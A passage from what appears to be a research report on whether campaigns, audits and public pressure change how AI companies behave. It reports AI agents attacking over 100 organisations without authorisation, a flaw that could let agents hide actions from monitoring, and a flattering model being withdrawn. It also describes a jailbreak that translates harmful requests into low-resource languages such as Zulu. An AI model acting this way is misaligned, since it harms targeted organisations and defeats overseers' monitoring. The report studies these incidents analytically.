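OpenAI's framework explains part of what happened in August. It gave the company reason to restrict Astra but less reason to pause other models, yet the two-week pause covered training for the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold, and a *Financial Times* report that it had dissolved the central team assessing such risks cast some doubt on how it would do so. OpenAI denied dissolving the team and said that specialist research leaders now reported to its head of safety.

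Expected regulation is harder to rule out as an explanation for the pauses. Reuters reported on 30 September, after both pauses had begun, that the FTC had confirmed its investigation, but Axios reported that the investigation had started before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Senator Josh Hawley had opened his own inquiry into OpenAI earlier in September. OpenAI's lawyers may have known more than the public did. The White House accord, which covers internal controls and outside auditors, can't explain the pauses directly because the companies signed it later and it has no legal force. But the prospect of stricter rules would have given OpenAI a reason to look careful, as Egorov and Harstad's model predicts.

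Unlike the catastrophe that campaigners fear, the breach also had identifiable victims. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Organisations like these can employ lawyers, and some are potential customers of OpenAI. The company therefore had good reason to stop its agents from attacking them, even if it did not care about humanity as a whole.

Staff may have had more direct influence over GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI halted its release because its researchers had raised safety concerns. This fits the idea that insiders have leverage, but the researchers also had evidence of unauthorised behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers felt that a flattering model was off but had little other evidence, and the company released it anyway. This suggests that staff are more persuasive when they can show a measured failure, though the danger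 from Astra was also much greater.

### Why did Anthropic delay its next model?

Anthropic's delay is harder to attribute to an incident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would start pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model in January instead of November. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the delay. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company moved more than 100 employees from improving models' capabilities to safety work.

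Incidents may still have mattered earlier. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in the Hugging Face breach, a large group of agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He also wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By his account, new evidence had persuaded him, and the early campaigners had asked too soon.

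Future regulation could be another reason. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. If Anthropic expects such a law, a 14-day trial is a small burden and helps it shape the details. A law would also remove the disadvantage of waiting alone. Citigroup similarly wanted its competitors to accept the limits it had accepted.

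*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a software engineer's blog, doubts whether the delay means much. Outsiders never saw Anthropic's original schedule and won't see training begin. The company had already mentioned the delay in its share prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before presenting it as a safety measure, and it released new models on 9 November. The author accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble. But Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough for it to resume.

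Embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees, could make such promises easier to check. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to have them in September. The blogger thezvi welcomes the arrangement in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but argues that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Outside review has already proved useful. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI safety, found a flaw that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

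OpenAI's announcement on 30 November was less concrete. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the thresholds could be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that OpenAI would publish its progress on that measure. Publishing the figures would be a change visible to outsiders, but the limits are still only a proposal.

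### Do campaigns matter indirectly?

Campaigners may have most of their influence in ways other than getting companies to grant their demands. Two campaigning non-profits, Encode AI and Guidelight AI Standards, helped to organise the staff letter. Encode had also co-sponsored SB 53, California's law on frontier developers. METR had promoted scaling policies in 2023, before most companies had one. When companies decided to admit outside evaluators, groups like METR already had the necessary expertise. Without the movement, the companies might have reacted to the breach more slowly or had fewer ideas about what to do.

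Campaigners may also influence companies through the people they hire. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Amodei asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. He writes that once a few had done so, the other companies nearly always took more interest in that practice. A campaign that persuades 50 sought-after researchers to care about safety could therefore do more than a petition with 50,000 names. But Amodei's story flatters his own company, and thezvi points out that some candidates may praise its practices because they want the job.

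The movement is also difficult to separate from the people it is supposed to have influenced. Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, seven years before PauseAI existed. Campaigners and company leaders may hold similar views because they read the same arguments, not because either group persuaded the other.

The letter could have had an effect even if it changed nobody's opinion about the risks. Suppose that a two-month pause would cost a company $1bn if its competitors carried on but only $200m if they stopped too, and that its managers would pay $500m for the extra safety. They would refuse to pause alone but would agree if they thought there was at least a 63% chance of the others joining them. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders and a signatory, valued the letter because it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. When each company can see that its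 competitors' senior scientists are worried too, it has more reason to expect those competitors to cooperate.

Events in September partly fit this idea. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. But agreeing in public is easier than pausing, and each company would gain most if the others paused while it carried on. OpenAI said in November that it was still making major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors followed comparable standards.

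### Does competition decide in the end?

Tegmark himself thinks that companies "succumb to the incentives", and the record since February supports this view. Anthropic weakened its promise to pause when it feared falling behind. OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks, and it kept selling its most capable public models. Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The companies are no closer to accepting the movement's central demand than they were in 2023, except on the condition that everybody else accepts it first.

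Competition better explains why these concessions were small than why the companies made them at all. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and its new system for monitoring models' reasoning needs 20% more computing power. A company that cared only about competing would have looked for measures that slowed it less, unless it thought another breach would set it back even more.

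Anthropic's six-week delay is weaker evidence against the competition argument than it seems, because the company may be able to wait that long because it is ahead. Lotz describes it as at the forefront of development, and in its February policy it promises delays only while it has a significant lead. If a competitor overtakes Anthropic before January and Anthropic still waits to finish its safety work, competition will have mattered less than the policy implies.

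## What happens to affected people who have no organisation?

Protests, lawsuits and resignations leave records, so researchers can easily study how companies respond to them. A harm that nobody protests about is easier to miss. Researchers can look for such harms by listing everyone exposed to the same risk and comparing what each group got from the company.

### Who got protection from Sora 2?

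OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Film studios, actors, the families of dead celebrities and private individuals all faced a similar risk, because a stranger could make a video using their characters, faces or voices without permission.

OpenAI's first rules gave private individuals more protection, on paper, than Hollywood studios, which were better organised. Copyright owners had to opt out if they didn't want their characters to appear, according to The Verge. But the policy on faces and voices was opt-in from the start, according to a joint statement reproduced in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025).

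The studios' position improved within days. Users made videos of SpongeBob, Pikachu and Mario, and eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* describes one in which SpongeBob gave a speech as a dictator. Cartoon Brew reported that talent agencies and studios warned clients to opt out, and that lawyers predicted copyright suits if OpenAI kept its policy. On 3 October, Altman's *Sora update #1* promised copyright owners control "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to keep a character out of Sora. OpenAI also planned to share revenue with owners who let people use their characters, according to Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app* (2025).

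Actors already had the opt-in rule, but OpenAI's safeguards didn't always enforce it. Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, complained to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, that Sora 2 could reproduce his face and voice. A talent agency called the unauthorised use of its clients' likenesses "exploitation, not innovation" (Michigan Public, 2025). On 20 October Cranston, the union, two large agencies, the agents' trade association and OpenAI issued their joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. It also promised to act quickly on complaints, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Tightens Sora 2 Likeness Controls, Joins SAG-AFTRA on Opt-In Protocol*.

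OpenAI had let users make videos of dead historical figures, who can't opt in. Some users made offensive videos of Martin Luther King Jr. On 16 October, OpenAI paused all videos of him at his estate's request and let other estates ask for the same.

| Group | Protection at launch | What changed in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Studios and other copyright owners | They had to opt out | A promise of control close to opt-in, and a plan to share revenue |
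| Estates of famous people | No need for their consent | A pause on videos of King; other estates could request a block |
| Actors | Opt-in, with faulty safeguards | Stronger safeguards and a promise to handle complaints quickly |
| Private individuals | Opt-in, with the same safeguards | The same stronger safeguards |

The stronger safeguards the actors won also covered private individuals, because the joint statement applied them to anyone who had not opted in. Cranston and his union did the work and millions of other people benefited, as in what Olson called the "exploitation of the great by the small".

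But private individuals were worse off when the safeguards failed. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, by Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), distinguishes four remedies for harm from AI. Recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it, and prevention avoids it. Sora's users had some recourse. According to eWeek, they could control who made or watched videos with their "cameo", a likeness they had recorded in the app. Someone who had never used Sora had no cameo to control, so she had to rely on prevention and, if that failed, find the video herself and complain. Cranston's fans could recognise him and tell him, but a video of an unknown woman might circulate around her office for weeks before anybody mentioned it to her.

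The groups may not have faced the same risk, which weakens the comparison. A video model can reproduce a famous actor from a short description if its training data contained enough footage of him, but someone would have to supply a picture of a private individual. Private individuals may therefore have appeared in fewer unauthorised videos, and OpenAI may have had fewer failures to fix in their case.

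### Do legal rights explain the difference?

The studios had copyright as well as organisation. An American court can award up to $150,000 for each work that somebody wilfully infringes, even if the owner can't prove a loss. A studio with 200 registered works could threaten a claim of up to $30m. OpenAI's lawyers could work that out without any campaign, so the law alone may explain why Altman changed the rule in three days.

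The law explains the actors' success less well. California and some other states protect performers' voices and likenesses, but no federal law did, as Vitrina's *Bryan Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and Agents Applaud Fixes to Open AI’s Sora 2* points out. OpenAI still answered them within three weeks. It had little reason to refuse, because they were asking it to enforce its own policy, and a public fight with Hollywood would have made the studios less willing to license their characters.

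King was famous, and his estate had a legal claim. Georgia's supreme court ruled in 1982 that the estate could control the commercial use of his image. Many ordinary families have no such right. California, for example, lets heirs control a dead person's likeness only if it had commercial value, which excludes nearly everyone.

A better test would compare people with the same legal rights who differ in how organised they are. A self-employed illustrator owns the copyright in her characters just as a studio does, and Altman's promise covered her too. But she had to discover that Sora could generate them, work out how to object and, if OpenAI ignored her, find a lawyer willing to take a small case. To claim the largest damages, she probably also needed to have registered her copyright in time. So it seems likely that legal rights influenced which rules OpenAI wrote, while organisation influenced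 who could get them enforced. The events of October 2025 can't confirm this, because the groups that publicly won something all had representatives, and most also had some legal claim.

The actors' campaign may eventually give private individuals more rights. SAG-AFTRA, the agencies and OpenAI all support the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law against digital replicas made without the person's consent. It would cover everyone, not just performers.

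### Can an audit replace a campaign?

Some harms are invisible to the people who suffer them. If facial-analysis software mistakes a woman for a man, she can't tell whether it makes the same mistake with one woman in a hundred or one in three. An auditor can test the software on many people and publish the error rate, without those affected having to organise.

For *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They ran them through gender-classification software from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. All three products were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men and much worse on darker-skinned women. The researchers sent the results to the companies before publishing them in February 2018.

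Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then checked whether publicly naming the companies had made a difference. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), they repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions by then.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error on lighter-skinned men, August 2018 |
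|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

The companies named in the audit all improved, and all ended up ahead of the two it had not named. Out of about 270 photographs of darker-skinned women, software from Amazon, which had not been named, got about 85 wrong, while software from Microsoft, which had, got about four wrong. Luck in the choice of pictures can't explain gaps this large.

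The comparison includes too few companies and has no starting point for two of them. If Amazon's error rate had been 51% in 2017, then Amazon, which wasn't named, would have improved by as much as Microsoft. The researchers also didn't choose the three named companies at random, and those companies may have been better at fixing their software anyway. IBM said it had already spent nine months on a more accurate version when the first audit came out. OpenAI made the same kind of claim about its parental controls, and outsiders can't easily check either claim. The audit is still a plausible cause, because the largest improvements were for the group whose treatment it had criticised.

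Amazon disputed the second audit, arguing that guessing a person's gender is a different task from matching faces, the service it promoted to police forces. The objection has some merit, but it also shows how a company can answer an audit without changing anything.

Companies made a bigger concession in June 2020, when millions of Americans were protesting about the police killing of George Floyd. Within one week, IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon stopped police from using its software for a year (a ban it later extended indefinitely), and Microsoft said it would not sell such software to American police until a federal law regulated it. The audits had given campaigners evidence, but for two years after the first audit the companies had kept selling to police, or trying to. So audits may have been enough to get a product fixed, but it took mass protest to restrict who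 could buy it.

Fixing a system also does not always give the affected people what they need. In *Saving Face* (2020), Raji and colleagues warned that audits of facial recognition can harm the people they are supposed to protect. A woman who lives under heavy police surveillance may not be better off once the cameras recognise her more accurately. Microsoft eventually decided to withdraw the feature that *Gender Shades* had tested, announcing in 2022 that its software would stop guessing people's gender, along with their age and emotion.

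### Who tests safeguards in Zulu?

People who speak less common languages are another scattered group, and they may not know that models can be less safe in their language. Developers do most of their safety training in English, so a model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer it in another language.

*Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) tested GPT-4 on 520 harmful requests, in English and in translations made with Google Translate. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the English requests. For 79% of the requests, it gave a harmful answer to at least one of the Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani translations. Anyone can use a free translation tool, so this weakness also endangered English speakers, and OpenAI had a reason to fix it even if it didn't care about its Zulu-speaking users.

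More recent tests suggest the problem has not gone away. In 2025 Singapore's AI Safety Institute led a joint exercise with bodies from countries including Japan, Kenya, France and the UK. They put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the strength of the safeguards varied with both the language and the kind of harm. Anybody can download the weights of both models, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude, whose weights are not public.

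We know less about what developers do when they learn of such gaps. Yong and colleagues told OpenAI about their results, but neither study included a follow-up test of the same developers months later, like the one Raji and Buolamwini ran. The models have improved a great deal since 2023, and some of that improvement presumably carries over to other languages whether or not anyone complained. A developer that fixes an open model can't replace the copies people have already downloaded.

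Auditors overlook some groups too. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong et al., 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers on language model safety and found that even widely spoken languages other than English got little attention. An audit helps people who have not organised only if a researcher decides to study them, which requires funding, data and somebody who speaks their language.

### Whom do companies consult?

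A company could learn about these problems earlier by asking the people affected. Organisations such as the OECD and Amnesty International advise AI developers to do so. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) analysed 56 such guidance documents from 29 organisations and found that one of the main aims was to give affected communities more power over decisions. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI, and interviewed ten of them, to find out what companies do in practice.

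Companies consult people mainly for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with the law. This is partly because of how they build software. In agile development, the most common method, a team shows early versions to its customer and revises them. In user-centred design, a team tests the product on the people who will operate it. A team that builds a hiring tool with these methods will talk to the employer who buys it and the recruiter who uses it. Neither method gives the team a reason to talk to the applicants the tool screens out, and user metrics don't cover them either.

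Consulting applicants would also take time and money, and no customer has agreed to pay for it. Kallina and colleagues cite an earlier interview study in which practitioners knew how to involve the public but rarely saw their employers do it, often because of the cost. Those practitioners were chosen for their interest in the subject, so other companies may do even less.

The survey is a better guide to ordinary AI companies than to frontier developers. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The site didn't let them select AI practitioners directly, so they used related skills and screening questions to find them. But they asked most questions about one system the respondent had worked on, which makes it harder for respondents to describe what a company ought to do instead of what it does.

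Frontier developers often consult organisations that speak for a wider public. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* names three that were helping it review how Claude handles political conversations and free expression: the Future of Free Speech, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Collective Intelligence Project. These groups have expertise that a typical voter lacks, but they also have their own views about free speech. A voter who disagrees with all three has no obvious way to contribute to the review.

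A company can also go directly to people who have not organised. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called *Collective Constitutional AI*, which asked about 1,000 Americans which principles a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on one another's suggestions. The following year Anthropic used a principle from the exercise, about respecting people with disabilities, in training Claude 3. Participants did not have to start a campaign, because Anthropic brought them together. But Anthropic also chose the question, the participants and which of their answers to use. A review cited by Kallina and colleagues found the same limit in most of the 80 academic software projects it covered, which involved outsiders but did not let them influence the main objectives.

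### What did voters lose in Anthropic's new rules?

In October 2026 Anthropic relaxed a rule that had protected a very large and scattered group. Its earlier usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with Claude, banned "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the version that took effect on 12 November no longer included the ban.

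Anthropic's old policy banned campaigns from using Claude to write each voter a different letter based on their age, address and voting record, even if every letter was truthful. The elections section of its *Usage Policy* now bans false information, impersonation and attempts to suppress turnout, but not personalised targeting itself. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* notes that deceptive targeting and misuse of personal data are still forbidden.

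The rules on personal data may still give voters some protection. One bans compiling data from several sources into profiles to sell or pass on without people's agreement, but only "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". Truthful targeting is no longer a prohibited use, so this rule may not apply to it. Other rules still forbid taking private information without permission and tracking people's online activities without their consent. How much protection voters have lost depends on how Anthropic interprets these rules together.

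Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the company revises the policy each year in response to its models' changing capabilities and feedback from customers. Campaigns and political consultants can give feedback as customers, but a voter who gets a letter written by Claude is affected even if she has never used Claude, and she probably won't know that Claude wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, the company had already loosened its political restrictions in 2025 after users complained that they hindered research, civic education and political writing, but it kept the ban on targeting voters.

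This does not prove that political customers asked for the latest change. The old rule was very broad, and Business Today cites preparing voter information in different languages as an example of what the new policy allows. The new rules also took effect nine days after the American midterm elections, too late to help any campaign.

Anthropic may also have decided that the ban prevented little harm. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) tested political messages written by GPT-4 on more than 8,000 people. The messages changed some minds, but those tailored to the reader's personal details were no more persuasive overall than the best generic ones. Newer models may be better at tailoring, and the study didn't measure whether people object to a campaign using their data for this. The difficulty with a change like this is that nobody has to ask the people affected. Customers who find a rule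 inconvenient can tell Anthropic why, but few voters knew the ban protected them.

### When do companies protect people without a campaign?

The same policy brings scattered groups both another loss and a gain. Customers who used Claude to write and publish articles automatically once had to arrange human review and disclose the use of AI. Rijo points out that automated publishing is no longer on the list of high-risk uses, so readers have lost those safeguards.

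People affected by important decisions appear to have gained some protection. The policy says that anyone subject to a decision about credit, housing or employment based on Claude's recommendation must be told that AI was involved. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must also review it first. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* indicates that the earlier duty to disclose applied when a customer delivered Claude's output directly to the person. Rejected job applicants rarely see that output, so the new wording should cover more of them.

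Job applicants have not visibly campaigned for this rule, and it burdens the employers who pay for Claude, so customer feedback can't fully explain Anthropic's policy. The severity of the harm explains the difference better, because losing a job or a home is worse than getting a tailored letter. Legal caution may also have contributed, given New York City's disclosure rule for hiring and the risk of discrimination lawsuits.

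Anthropic has also acted on harms that it found itself. In September 2026 it reported that a French advertising agency had used Claude to run about 70 websites posing as independent local news outlets, which had published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. Few real people engaged with most of the articles, so there were hardly any readers to complain. Anthropic banned the agency and wrote a clearer rule against such networks. It had its own reasons to act, because fake sources can mislead AI models that search the web, including Claude.

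Other protections came before any visible campaign. Three of Grok's competitors, for example, already refused to sexualise photographs of real people. Anthropic now requires dangerous equipment under Claude's control to stop or hold a safe state if the connection fails, which protects bystanders who may not know that an AI is operating the equipment. It has also banned "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models, which can't organise and may not be capable of suffering. That ban costs the company almost nothing, because few customers pay for Claude in order to abuse it.

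These examples show that companies protect some people who haven't organised, but those people usually can't check that the protection works. Anthropic's customers must tell a rejected applicant that AI was involved, but they don't have to name Anthropic or Claude. If an employer skips the required human review, the applicant can't tell which AI company's rules the employer broke or where to report it.

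## What do studies of many cases show?

An individual case can show how a company came to change its conduct. To learn how often companies do so, and whether organised groups usually do better than unorganised ones, researchers have to record the same facts about many cases. Three studies have done this for AI systems, but none directly compares organised and unorganised groups, so the best evidence on that point comes from other industries.

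### How often does a design change follow an outcry?

The largest of the three studies, by Xiao and colleagues, counted what followed 1,060 AI incidents. Advocacy groups joined only 16 of the 95 public outcries, while the general public joined 70 and affected users joined 28 (some outcries involved more than one group). A change to an AI system's design followed 112 incidents, or 11%.

Xiao and colleagues published totals for outcries and for design changes, but not how many incidents had both, so the totals can't show whether the two are related. About ten incidents would have both by chance if they were unrelated, while an overlap of 40 would show a clear association. The published totals are compatible with either number. Even a large overlap would not show what caused the design changes.

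The count of outcries is also uncertain. The researchers checked the language model's coding of outcry on only 20 incidents, half with an outcry and half without, and the model coded 17 correctly. Because outcries are rare, even a small error rate could distort the count. If the model caught 90% of real outcries and wrongly recorded an outcry in 5% of the other incidents, about 45 of the 95 outcries would be real and 50 would be mistakes. The true error rate may be much lower, but a check of 20 incidents is too small to rule out errors on this scale.

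How responsive the AI industry looks in this repository also depends on what counts as a response, including whether an investigation does. While preparing their categories, the researchers judged that 671 of the incidents (63%) had led to something more tangible than a statement, such as a refund, a redesign, a staff change or an investigation with consequences. In the final coding, only 28% of incidents led to a reform, such as a redesign, a withdrawal or a new policy.

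### Why do organisations abandon AI systems?

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, instead started with systems that had been abandoned. In October 2025 they searched the same repository's records of how organisations had responded for words such as "termination" and "withdrawal". The repository then had 2,109 entries. They found 143 entries and discarded 52, for example because the organisation had only updated the system or had later brought it back. That left 91 abandoned systems, fewer than 5% of all entries.

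They also surveyed people who build or manage AI systems, because a project that fails before release rarely makes the news. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 systems their organisations had abandoned and five they thought their organisations should have abandoned. The researchers recorded every reason that seemed to have contributed in each case.

| Reason | 91 systems in the public repository | 17 systems in the survey |
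|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Feedback from users, staff, campaigners or others | 45 (49%) | 8 (47%) |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 (41%) | 1 (6%) |
| Problems in development, such as poor data or performance | 23 (25%) | 14 (82%) |
| Organisational dynamics, such as changed priorities | 10 (11%) | 9 (53%) |
| Lack of money, time or expertise | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

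The paper's text gives slightly different numbers for four of the public counts, including 48 instead of 45 for feedback, but the contrast between the columns remains. The survey suggests that organisations abandon AI more often because the system doesn't work well enough or costs too much than for ethical reasons, although the public cases alone would suggest that ethical reasons are the main ones.

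The survey is far too small to settle the question. The researchers recruited respondents through their professional networks, and five of the 17 systems went ahead. Many of the others were internal tools or prototypes, such as a program to summarise notifications for software engineers. By contrast, 77 of the 91 systems in the repository had already reached the public. A frontier developer deciding whether to withdraw a popular chatbot is in a different position from a team whose prototype has run out of data.

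Feedback contributed to about half of the cases in both columns, but this doesn't show that pressure works. The category includes angry users, civil rights groups and investigative journalists, so it mixes mobilised publics with proxies. Chappidi and Singh also didn't examine systems that stayed in use. If half of those had drawn similar feedback, we could infer nothing about its influence from its presence in half of the abandoned cases.

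An organisation's own explanation doesn't always show whether criticism influenced its decision. Critics faulted Alpaca, a language model from Stanford University, for producing misinformation. When the university took it offline, its spokesperson cited the cost of keeping it running. Cost may have been the only reason, or the criticism may have made the university less willing to pay it.

### Which campaigns against algorithms succeeded?

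An earlier study, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), did include systems that survived. It examined 40 systems that critics wanted their owners to abandon. By the time of the study, 24 were gone and 16 were still in use. Most were older kinds of AI, such as programs that predicted crime, graded exams or decided how much care a disabled person should receive.

The researchers built a timeline for each system from news reports, court documents and social media. They found that organisations gave up consumer products faster than systems they used on other people. Consumers usually know that a product exists and can stop using it, while people assessed by a police force or welfare office may not know that an algorithm is involved.

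Two of their cases show the difference. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa. When a user posted on Instagram that it had given her harmful advice, a senior official accused her of lying. The post spread, the official withdrew the accusation, and the charity shut Tessa down soon after. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of care that disabled people received at home. The state stopped using the algorithm only after three years, when a court had ruled against it.

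Legal action took even more effort in Idaho, where another algorithm had reduced people's care. Lawyers for the people affected spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to win a settlement. At $300 an hour, that time alone would have cost $600,000. No one whose care was cut could reasonably have paid these costs individually, so the case depended on a proxy.

Publicity sometimes worked much faster. Oregon had spent four years on an algorithm that screened reports of child neglect, but it decided to stop using it two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about a similar one. By then, a senator had also asked officials about racial bias. Some Zoom users complained that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin. The company responded only after one of their posts went viral, by inviting the person who wrote it to a private call.

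Johnson and colleagues write that highly visible cases were "significantly more likely" to get a timely response, but they published no statistical test of this. They chose cases with plenty of public documentation and stopped adding them once new ones no longer produced new themes. Organisations abandoned 60% of the systems in these cases, but because of how the cases were chosen, that figure is not a success rate for campaigns. Chappidi and Singh's figure of under 5% is not a success rate either, because it includes incidents in which nobody had asked for the system to be abandoned.

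The finding about consumer products probably applies to frontier developers, since it rests on differences in what people know and whether they can leave. It suggests that ChatGPT's users will get quicker answers than job applicants assessed by an employer using the same model. Johnson and colleagues also found that stand-alone products were easier to abandon than systems that other processes depended on. Companies increasingly build products on a few developers' models, so some harmful models may become harder to withdraw.

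### What makes boycotted companies concede?

Research on boycotts measures concessions more directly. The sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts that major American newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005. About a quarter of the targeted companies conceded, according to his profile on the Scholars Strategy Network. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) found that a company was more likely to concede when the boycott received a great deal of media attention, and that this effect was stronger if the company's reputation had recently declined.

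Media attention matters because most boycotts do little to a company's sales and mainly threaten its image, as King explained in the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?* A company whose reputation was recently damaged has more reason to fear another bad story, and its managers may expect the public to believe it.

The results don't establish that coverage caused the concessions. Newspapers may write more about boycotts with serious accusations or strong public support, and companies may concede for those reasons. But the interaction with reputation is harder to explain by such factors, because they would have to matter more at companies whose reputations had fallen.

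A second study, *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King 2011), looked at which boycotts get attention. For each of 133 boycotts, it counted the articles about the target in the six months after the first reports. It then compared boycotts by the size of the group behind them, controlling for the company's industry and how often the press had covered it before.

| Who sponsored the boycott | Rate of further coverage, compared with informal groups |
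|---|---|
| Large organisation (4,000 members or more) | More than 10 times |
| Medium-sized organisation (400 to 3,999 members) | About 5 times |
| Small organisation (50 to 399 members) | Nearly 4 times |

The gap between formal organisations of any size and informal groups is clear, but the differences between large, medium and small organisations could be due to chance. The average target got only 0.59 further articles, so even a tenfold difference might mean one or two extra stories. Support from a celebrity nearly quadrupled the rate of further articles, which suggests that a famous supporter can partly make up for a scattered group's lack of organisation.

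Together, King's two studies suggest that organised groups get more press coverage and that coverage makes concessions more likely, but neither study tested both steps. Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) overstates the evidence when it reports that larger and more organised sponsors are more likely to succeed, because the study it describes measured newspaper coverage and share prices, not concessions.

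The share prices suggest a more limited role for organisation. Targets lost an average of 0.46% of their value when activists announced a boycott. The loss varied with the target's size, spare cash and reputation, but not clearly with the sponsor's size. In an earlier study of 342 protests that *The New York Times* covered, King and a colleague found that share prices fell by 0.1% for each paragraph about the protest. The number of protesters and sponsoring organisations had no effect, according to BYU News. Investors seem to have reacted to how much attention a protest got.

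### Do companies change without conceding?

A company can also respond to a boycott without doing what the boycotters demand. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for advertising during television programmes that the group considered indecent. Two months later the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television". This response was symbolic, because declaring support for values doesn't commit a company to sponsoring different programmes.

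McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, studied this tactic in a sample of 221 boycotts and called such statements prosocial claims. These claims dilute bad publicity by drawing attention to a company's good works, without answering the accusation or admitting that it has merit. An AI company would use the same tactic if it responded to complaints about teenagers' safety by announcing a donation to schools. A researcher who counted such announcements as concessions would overstate the activists' success.

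Symbolic responses sometimes lead to larger changes. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) describes a study that followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009. About 22% of the 210 boycotts against them ended in a concession. Over the same period, the share of companies with a board committee on social responsibility rose from about 13% to 28%, and the share that published a report on the subject rose from almost none to about 26%. The companies activists targeted most often were the most likely to take these steps.

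Writing a social responsibility report takes expertise, and some companies hired former activists for the work. These new staff had a reason to keep pressing for change from within. After years of protests about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, Nike set up a committee and published its first report in 2001. It later became much more open to activists. But these reports were becoming fashionable anyway, so activists didn't cause the whole increase in reporting. AI companies' safety frameworks and teams could have a similar effect, unless managers dissolve the teams or rewrite the frameworks when competition increases.

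The boycott studies apply only partly to AI developers. They cover the years before social media became important, when a campaign needed a newspaper to reach the public. ChatGPT's users attracted attention and got the flattering version of GPT-4o withdrawn without being organised. The boycotted companies were also all publicly traded, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held for most of the period this report covers. The finding about reputation seems more likely to apply to them, because a developer that has just had a scandal still has more to lose from the next one.

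### Does organisation matter more than the size of the harm?

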